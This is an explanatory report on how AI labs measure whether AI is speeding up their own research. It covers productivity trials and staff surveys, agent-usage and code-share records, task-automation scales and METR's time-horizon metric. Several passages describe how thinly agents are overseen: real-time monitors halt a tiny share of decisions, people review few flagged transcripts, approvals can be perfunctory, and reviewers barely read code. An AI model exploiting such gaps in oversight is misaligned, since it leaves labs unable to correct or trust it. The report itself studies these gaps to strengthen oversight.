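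To find out where the important ideas came from, a laboratory would also have to keep a record of its major improvements. The record would show how much compute each one saved, who or what proposed it, who carried it out, which AI model they used, and how long staff think it would have taken without AI. Staff should make the first entry when the improvement is made, before they know how important it will be, and review it some months later, since Anthropic's early impressions changed when it looked more closely. The record should include improvements that nobody attributed to AI, because the small AI contributions that interviews miss are most likely to be found there.

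Experiments inside the laboratory could replace some of the guesswork about weights. Ho and Whitfill argue for such experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who weigh researchers against compute every week.

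Laboratories will not want to publish much of this, since a list of their best ideas and the compute behind them would be very useful to a competitor. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies share sensitive measurements with auditors, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the distribution of compute and the capital share of spending, possibly publishing only industry totals. Those totals would not show whether one laboratory had crossed its own threshold, so an auditor has to see that laboratory's figures.

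## Measuring how much faster researchers work

To estimate AI's contribution to progress, an assessor needs to know how much more researchers get done with AI than without it. There are two common ways to measure this. In a randomised trial, experimenters randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare how long they take. In a survey, staff estimate the difference themselves. Surveys are much cheaper and easy to run inside a laboratory, but they have tended to give higher figures than experiments.

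Trials usually report the change in how long tasks take, while surveys usually report how many times as fast people work. A task that takes 20 per cent less time is done 1.25 times as fast, and someone who works four times as fast does the same work in a quarter of the time.

### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

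Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, AI could not influence what counted as a task. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. When allowed to use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own hours, including time spent on corrections after another developer's review.

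Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed the cut had been 20 per cent, but tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39 per cent reduction in time and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

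This result is no longer a good measure of what AI can do for programmers. The models are long out of date, and more than half of the developers had never used Cursor before. They also knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to add. The gap between how much the developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect is still relevant, because every survey of researcher speed-up depends on people's ability to judge it.

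### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools that included coding agents. The results, which METR (2026) reported in February, cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The new recruits took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low.

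The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR offered $50 an hour for work they would choose themselves. The pay cut from $150 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand.

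Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on six of them and eight hours on each of the other four, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 62, a speed-up of 1.6 times. If the developer submits only the first six tasks to a trial, the trial finds a speed-up of 1.1 times. Random assignment can't correct this, because it covers only the tasks that were submitted. METR warns that the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from its trial.

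Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR expects the selection problems to grow as models improve. This kind of trial will therefore be least informative when the speed-up is largest and a laboratory most needs to measure it.

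Both trials concerned software development, and there is hardly any public trial evidence on AI research itself. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which twelve applied AI researchers, in three teams, had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with any of several AI tools. The researchers found AI useful for reviewing literature, refining ideas and carrying out plans they had already specified, but they struggled to check and combine its output before the deadline. No group worked without AI, so the pilot gives no estimate of speed-up. It suggests that a trial should time the whole project, including the checking, not just the writing of code and text.

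### What people mean by "faster"

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but respondents have to understand what they are estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety research group, lists several things that a company might mean by a fourfold "productivity uplift":

- AI is as useful as having all staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
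- AI is as useful as having four times as many staff.
- The work that staff did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.

Four times as many people are less useful than the same people working four times as fast, because a larger staff has to divide up the work and coordinate it. The third meaning can give a high figure even when AI adds little, because people take on tasks they would never have bothered with before. METR (2026) gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the week is 40 hours long, all of its work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3.9 times. But if the website is barely useful, the week was worth little more than an ordinary one.

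METR asked about value as well as speed when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. One question was how long respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but the medians for the three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a larger gap.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also looked into the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

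Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the people and their work were different, but the developers in the trial had also believed that AI gave them a gain of about that size. Those developers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. METR knows of no other study that has both surveyed and measured the same people on the same quantity, so nobody can say whether dividing by 1.5 would correct survey results from other people or about later models.

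### Sixteen people at Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to find that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The model had reached the top of the useful range on most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model had a more than 50 per cent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for such a researcher, given three months of improvements to the tools and software around it.

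Eleven called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Some of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their views, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company contacted all five and reported that each had either judged an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

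METR reviewed this part of the report in March and April, and in May it published its conclusion that the evidence was inadequate to support that rating. It had seen the questionnaire, which Anthropic has not published. The lowest answer available on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have been recorded as answering "unlikely". The scale could not distinguish 40 per cent from 1 per cent, which a company has to be able to do before it calls a risk very low.

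The wording also favored ruling the threshold out. The title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for its next tier of safeguards, and the opening line described staff's answers as a main input to the decision about it. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing, the small sample and the follow-up conversations minor issues. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of what they had said.

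The follow-ups seem to me a larger problem than that, because only the five received them. If some of the other eleven had also misread the question, by imagining a harder threshold, nobody would have found out. METR also discovered that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the accurate result was fifteen answers of "under 50 per cent" and one missing answer, not sixteen negative ones.

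METR's more serious objection was to the report's overall argument that a model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher cannot automate all of AI research. AI might speed up progress dramatically without automating all of the research, for instance by running and analysing all the experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic had just adopted version 3.0 of its policy, under which such an acceleration could meet the threshold by itself, but the survey's main question did not cover it.

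METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time it finished the review, it had the results of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but requested no redactions.

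### What changed in the next survey

In its spring 2026 surveys on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people the replacement question and asked a larger group about productivity. The table compares these surveys with one from August 2025, in which Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work.

| Survey | Respondents | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
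|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | No result reported | About 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 said already, 3 said likely within three months (before the follow-up) | Median 2 times, range 1.3 to 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 on replacement, 130 on productivity | 1 said already, 4 gave it a 50 per cent chance within three months | About 4 times |

This time Anthropic did not follow up with the people who thought replacement was possible, though it suspected that fewer would have held that view if it had. The survey also mattered less to the decision. The conclusion that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold was based mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, which was informed by talking with staff and observing their work.

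The answers about replacement hardly changed between the two models. Five of 16 people thought that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or would be able to within three months, and five of 18 thought the same of Mythos Preview. Yet Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's capability index. A survey this small could easily miss a real change. If the 16 had been a random sample, five positive answers would be consistent with anything from 11 to 59 per cent of all technical staff holding that view.

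The productivity estimates changed, but Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had not explained what the estimates measured or how the survey worked. Redwood's own rough guess was that AI was about as useful as having all staff work 1.55 times as fast. It thought well-informed employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself thinks the true gain is somewhat lower than fourfold, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

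The staff's estimate could be right even though Anthropic said in August that its research was not yet twice as fast, because labour is only one input to research. But the staff may also have been wrong, and outsiders can't tell which without a definition of productivity or a measurement to compare with the estimate.

### A better survey

A good survey would define one quantity and illustrate it with an example, such as a website that saves a lot of time but adds little value. A laboratory could ask what fraction of last month's useful results a team would have produced without AI, since value reflects progress better than speed on individual tasks does. Any question about a threshold should accept any probability from 0 to 100 per cent, as METR recommends, and should use neutral wording. If the company follows up, it should choose respondents at random, regardless of their answers.

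There is less agreement about whom to ask. METR would prioritise managers and people who study productivity, because they are closer to being experts on AI's value to the company. Redwood Research would prefer employees who understand the definitions in detail and have thought about forecasting, even if they are not typical of the staff. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. It recognised, though, that people with little experience of a model may not know what it can do. A laboratory can survey all three groups and report each separately. Wide disagreement between the groups is a reason to distrust the average.

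The same people should answer the same questions every few months. Their errors are then more likely to be similar each time, so a change in their answers is more informative than any single result. They should also predict what they will answer next time. Respondents to METR's survey expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027, up from 2 times in March 2026, and METR hopes to ask them again. Repeating the questions shows whether people are consistent but not whether they are right. As a further check, METR suggests asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from a few of them, chosen at random. When METR asked hypothetically, the median respondent was willing to give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI.

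### A better trial

METR has proposed several ways to reduce the selection problems. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, or give everyone a fixed set of tasks. It could also assign AI use by person rather than by task, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment harder and the results less precise.

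A laboratory has options that METR lacks. It can draw tasks at random from its own project lists instead of letting participants choose them, and it can make participation a normal part of the job. It could also give a new model to randomly chosen teams first while the others keep the previous model for a few weeks. Researchers would accept this more readily than working without AI, and the comparison would show how much the new model adds. Multiplying the gains from successive models would give a rough total. For example, three gains of 1.3 times would make a total gain of about 2.2 times. The errors would accumulate too, and the total would leave out anything gained before the first comparison.

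The number of tasks needed is manageable, at least when the tasks are short. METR's first trial had 246 tasks, and its confidence interval extended by a factor of about 1.17 on either side of the estimate. If a model truly doubled researchers' speed, a trial of that size with equally variable tasks would typically give an interval of about 1.7 to 2.3 times. But METR asked developers to split up anything longer than two hours, whereas a research project can take weeks. A laboratory would complete far fewer projects in the same time. People who don't know which group produced which result would also have to judge the quality of the results, because teams with the better model might finish sooner but do worse work.

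### Why a perfect measurement would not be enough

Even if a laboratory knew exactly how much faster its researchers work, the effect on the pace of progress would depend on how much labour matters relative to compute, which is disputed. Redwood Research's best guess is that staff working four times as fast would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, but the other weights for labour it considers somewhat plausible give 1.3 to 2.1 times, a range that spans a threshold set at doubling the pace. METR notes that an individual's speed-up also leaves out research that AI agents do on their own and gains from reorganising the company around them. Both are likely to matter more as automation advances.

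## Reading laboratories' records of AI use

Laboratories can also gather evidence without volunteers or questionnaires, because their systems record code changes, experiments and agent sessions, which they can count while the work goes on. In a July note on measuring agents, METR (2026) distinguished AI's contribution to the inputs of research from the resulting progress. Records of AI use mostly concern the inputs, so they are leading indicators, but recorded use can also rise without any acceleration in research.

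### Agents, spending and experiments at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates. The total includes agents that run at the same time and subagents, which other agents start. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time.

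Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but the figure measures how long agents ran, not how much they produced. If a researcher runs four agents on the same bug for two hours and keeps the best fix, that adds a full agent-workday to the count for one fix. If better agents did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall from 3.1 to 1.55, even though research might be going faster.

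Agent use varies widely among OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI calculates these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so they would rise if it raised its prices. It also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The wide variation suggests that an average such as 3.1 agent-workdays describes few people well. The average could keep rising because of a few heavy users while most of the staff worked much as before.

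The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research progress than running time or spending. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose as researchers adopted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's compute also grew significantly at the same time. A laboratory that doubles its chips can run twice as many experiments of the same size without help from AI. With a fixed number of chips, it can still double the count by halving the size of each experiment, although results from smaller experiments are less likely to hold at full scale. A better record would group experiments by size and show how many led to a change in the main training run.

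OpenAI also classified the text its agents produced by type of research work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August that category had grown further, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision about which experiment to run may take a paragraph while the code for it takes thousands of lines. An agent could greatly influence a laboratory's research direction while writing little about it.

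Some records of routine work, such as requests for technical help, may be more informative. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and as far as the company knows, they have not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This suggests that agents have shortened the wait for help that used to hold up experiments, though OpenAI hasn't published how much time researchers save.

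OpenAI's warning that overall progress probably won't keep up applies to all of these figures. A new idea must be designed, tested, debugged and integrated into a main training run, and a failure at any step can delay the rest. OpenAI also expects that compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

### When an agent succeeds

Success rates are harder to collect than running time, but they show whether the agents' work was useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave to agents, and grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. Between January and July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

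Based on the same measurements, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The frequent interventions fit that definition, but they are also a reason not to treat the agents' hours as equivalent to those of independent researchers.

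Anthropic has also published success rates, but it defines success more strictly than OpenAI does. In *When AI builds itself*, it reported that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate Claude model judged the sessions and counted a success only if the agent clearly finished the task without needing corrections. OpenAI could count a task as a success even if a researcher had to correct the agent once, so the two companies' rates can't be compared directly.

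Both rates depend on which tasks people choose to delegate. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may stop giving them unsuitable tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the model has not changed. If researchers become more confident and delegate harder tasks, the overall rate can fall while the model improves. Grouping tasks by difficulty corrects for some of these effects. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which may leave out much of the ambiguous work that makes research difficult.

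A falling intervention rate is similarly ambiguous, because people intervene less when agents make fewer mistakes but also when reviewers stop looking for mistakes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the rate does not show whether people understand the code or are only reacting to its results. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". To find out whether people are missing mistakes, a laboratory could have reviewers carefully check a random sample of sessions in which nobody intervened.

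### Anthropic's code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, its coding agent. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

The share of new code written by AI has nearly stopped being useful as a measure of acceleration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report a share of at least 75 per cent, according to Bodkin and colleagues, though the companies may count it differently. The share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it will barely move however much more AI speeds up the work. It also doesn't distinguish well between companies.

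The amount of code per engineer has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The introduction to the same report gives the baseline as 2021–2025 instead. Output had already begun to rise in 2025, so the two baselines should give different multiples. A threshold based on this count would have to specify the baseline years.

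The two figures are also hard to reconcile. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand, and merges 800 today. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of the 800, the other 160 lines came from elsewhere, which is more than the engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more code than before. Anthropic gives the probable explanation in a footnote: its system for attributing code has gaps, and the remainder includes automatically generated code that neither Claude nor a person wrote. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher than 80 per cent.

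Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The count still helps date the change. Output per engineer began to rise when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they had little reason to inflate the count deliberately.

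### How eight times the code becomes one and a half times the progress

A worked example shows how much an increase in code can differ from an increase in progress. All the assumptions are invented except the eightfold increase, and rework in 2024 is set to zero for simplicity.

| What the laboratory counts | Assumption | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged | Anthropic's figure | 8 times |
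| Finished changes | Each change takes twice as many lines as before | 4 times |
| Finished changes, excluding rework | A quarter of them repair or replace recent code | 3 times |
| Improvements in the main training run | Senior staff can check only 1.5 times as many as before | 1.5 times |

If the amount of code doubled again, to 16 times the 2024 level, the last figure would still be 1.5, because the senior staff would work no faster and the extra changes would wait in a queue. An assessor who saw only the first row would conclude that research had sped up again.

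Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck of this kind, and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue. A laboratory can shorten the review queue by reviewing less carefully, but more faults may then get through, and repairing them adds more lines of code to the count. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had increased while human review comments per line had fallen. Companies' internal projects may differ, but they face the same pressure on review.

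Automated review can take over some of the work. Anthropic estimates that its AI reviewer would have stopped roughly one in three of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on its public chat service, claude.ai, before they reached users. The existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer would have helped, but most of them would still have got through.

Some of the additional code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service for developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly worth making, but they do little to bring the next model closer, so counting them as four years of AI research would greatly overstate progress.

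Code production has also risen sharply outside the AI laboratories. GitHub, the largest platform for sharing software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. The world's software is unlikely to have been improving fourteen times as fast.

The available estimates of Anthropic's overall pace are also much lower than eightfold. In its August risk report, the company said its research was not yet twice as fast. It also said in that report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup, according to a summary by Globaia.

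### Epoch's list of research tasks

Counts of code miss most of what researchers do, so Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes starting from a list of researchers' tasks. Economists use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, to estimate which work AI could automate, but its descriptions are too broad to describe AI research well. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost anything an AI laboratory does.

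Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories:

- deciding what to work on and where to put resources
- designing experiments and systems
- building code and datasets
- running training, tests and services
- analysing results
- communicating findings and decisions

Each category has subcategories. "Running", for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service for users reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that need research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because experts disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

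Epoch AI then rated each task according to how much current AI systems automate it.

| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and combines the parts |
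| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

A shared scale would make companies' reports much easier to compare. At present, nobody can say whether 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday represents more automation than an 80 per cent share of merged code. If both companies rated the same tasks on the same scale, an outsider could see, for instance, that AI led the monitoring of training runs at one company and only assisted with it at the other. The outsider could also see which tasks humans still did, and those are the most likely bottlenecks.

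OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted different parts of Epoch AI's proposal. OpenAI used the proposal's list of tasks to classify its agents' text, but didn't publish a level of automation for each task. Anthropic used the proposal's levels of automation, but applied them to a task list it built from its own records. Their results therefore still can't be compared.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective, and that a list of tasks based on human work could cover the wrong tasks if future AI systems do research very differently. For example, AI systems might not need to write summary memos for each other, so that task could stay at a low level forever without slowing research down.

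### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic published its results in September, along with measurements of agent oversight and compute use. As of August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. It organised them into a tree of 542 items, 378 of them in the most detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

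This is a much better measure of automation than lines of code, because it also covers work that produces no code. But if many tasks were already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to level 4 within a few months. The rise from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent therefore does not mean that research became 26 times as automated, let alone 26 times as fast.

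The line between those levels is also a matter of judgement. If a fifth of all the work lies close to the line and the judge puts half of that work on each side, a stricter judge could report 16 per cent instead of 26, and a more generous one could report 36. The judge's errors would affect the trend less if the same judge rated all the tasks, so a laboratory that changes its judge should have the new one rate the earlier tasks again. It should also have people rate a sample independently, since two Claude models may make the same mistakes.

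New tasks can also raise the share of tasks that AI leads. If AI leads 1 task in 100 and staff then give it 34 more that they would never have done themselves, it leads 35 of 134, or 26 per cent, even though it still leads only 1 of the original 100. Laboratories can guard against this by reporting the share for a fixed list of tasks as well as for the current one.

Even if the 26 per cent is exactly right, it gives only a rough idea of how much faster people work. Suppose the percentages refer to the time each kind of work would take without AI. Claude leads 26 per cent of the work, collaborates on 64 per cent and has less effect on the remaining 10 per cent, which we assume takes as long as before. If staff need a tenth of the time for work Claude leads and half the time for work it collaborates on, all the work takes 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.446 of the old time, a speed-up of about 2.2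 times. If collaborating saves only a fifth of the time, the speed-up is about 1.6 times. The result depends heavily on how much time Claude saves on work it doesn't lead, which the scale doesn't measure.

Anthropic's oversight figures indicate how much the agents now do. In August, its real-time monitor stopped about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions, or roughly 20,000. A second system, which examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of the most serious. Like agent-hours, the number of decisions does not measure progress, since an agent that tries ten wrong approaches makes more decisions than one that finds the right approach immediately. But the figures show that people can review only a very small part of what agents do.

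### Five organisational measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, five of which concern how a company organises its work and resources. The table shows their ratings, where "confidentiality" means how sensitive the information would be for the company.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Feasibility | Main weakness | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | People spend more time directing AI and reviewing its work | Moderate: needs tracking software and privacy protections | Time spent is a poor guide to output, and priorities change | Low to moderate |
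| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Fewer people do the work, or the gap between them widens | Moderate to high: staff records exist, but performance is hard to standardise | Hiring depends on funding and strategy | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of compute | A larger share goes to internal agents | Moderate to high: companies already track compute but must classify its uses | Efficiency gains and customer demand also change the shares | High |
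| Compute's share of research spending | Compute grows relative to labour and other costs | High: mostly ordinary accounting | Larger training runs and dearer chips also raise it | Moderate |
| What AI may do without approval | Agents may take more important actions alone | Moderate to high: companies already make these decisions | Written rules may differ from practice | Moderate to high |

Headcount is the easiest of these to misread. Until AI can do the whole job, it can make each remaining researcher more valuable. A laboratory whose agents need people to choose directions and check results may well hire more staff even as AI takes over research. A stable or growing staff is therefore weak evidence against automation.

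Compute's share of spending can mislead in the other direction. If a laboratory spends $100 million on researchers and $200 million on compute, compute makes up 67 per cent of the total. If chips then become 50 per cent more expensive and the laboratory buys the same number, the share rises to 75 per cent although nobody has automated anything. Chan and colleagues suggest combining this metric with the distribution of compute, which would show whether the extra money went to agents or to training.

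Anthropic's published breakdown of compute covers the week from 13 to 20 July 2026, and a single week may be unusual if a large training run has just started or finished. Anthropic warns that the split between safety research and other research doesn't directly measure effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

Permissions are worth recording because they change people's role in research. If an agent may start a large training run on its own, research no longer has to wait for a person to approve the run. But an approval that takes two seconds is hardly different from no approval, so the written rules need checking against the logs. A company could record how long each approval took and how often the reviewer refused or changed the request.

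All five measures can miss a large increase in research speed, a weakness that matters for a threshold. Research can be almost entirely automated and still wait for people at one step, such as choosing a direction. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly. Raising that share from 50 to 60 per cent increases the overall speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original. Raising it from 90 to 95 per cent, a change half as large in the records, increases the speed from 10 to 20 times the original. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could accelerate progress dramatically while the metrics barely change.

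### What outsiders can see

Companies collect nearly all of these figures themselves, and they might exaggerate automation to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data by a standard procedure. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor measures such as these with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

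Evidence shown to an outside assessor may still be withheld from the public. METR could share the main conclusions of its November assessment freely, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redacted items were hard to describe without revealing them. The records that a company is willing to publish may therefore be the least informative about where its progress comes from.

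Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which its published measurements would trigger limits on development. If Anthropic reported next year that Claude leads 60 per cent of its research, its policy would not require any response to that number alone.

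## Testing models for research ability

A laboratory can test a new model as soon as training ends, but its effect on the pace of progress appears only after the model has helped build its successors. Test scores are therefore leading indicators. Unlike records of AI use, they also don't depend on which tasks staff choose to delegate.

Every test needs a goal, a way of scoring and a time limit, and a lot of research has none of these. Researchers often have to work out what would count as success. They coordinate with other teams that share their chips and code, and they may wait months to learn whether a promising idea works in a full training run. Someone also has to choose the problem, which the designers of most tests have already done. A good score is evidence about the whole job only if the parts missing from the test are no harder for AI than the parts in it.

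### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon. The method has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do each task against the clock. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, so that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
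4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the formula

chance of success = σ(*k* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*))

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. The function σ is the one that capability indices use. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles.

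| Task length | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

If a laboratory needs agents that succeed four times out of five, it can use this model only for tasks of up to an hour. The horizon is different from the time the model spends working, which may be much shorter. It applies only to tasks like those in the test, which mostly involve software.

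The human times are the weakest part of the method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons are therefore better suited to a threshold for the rate of progress than to one for a fixed level. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size could trigger a fixed-level threshold more than four months early or late.

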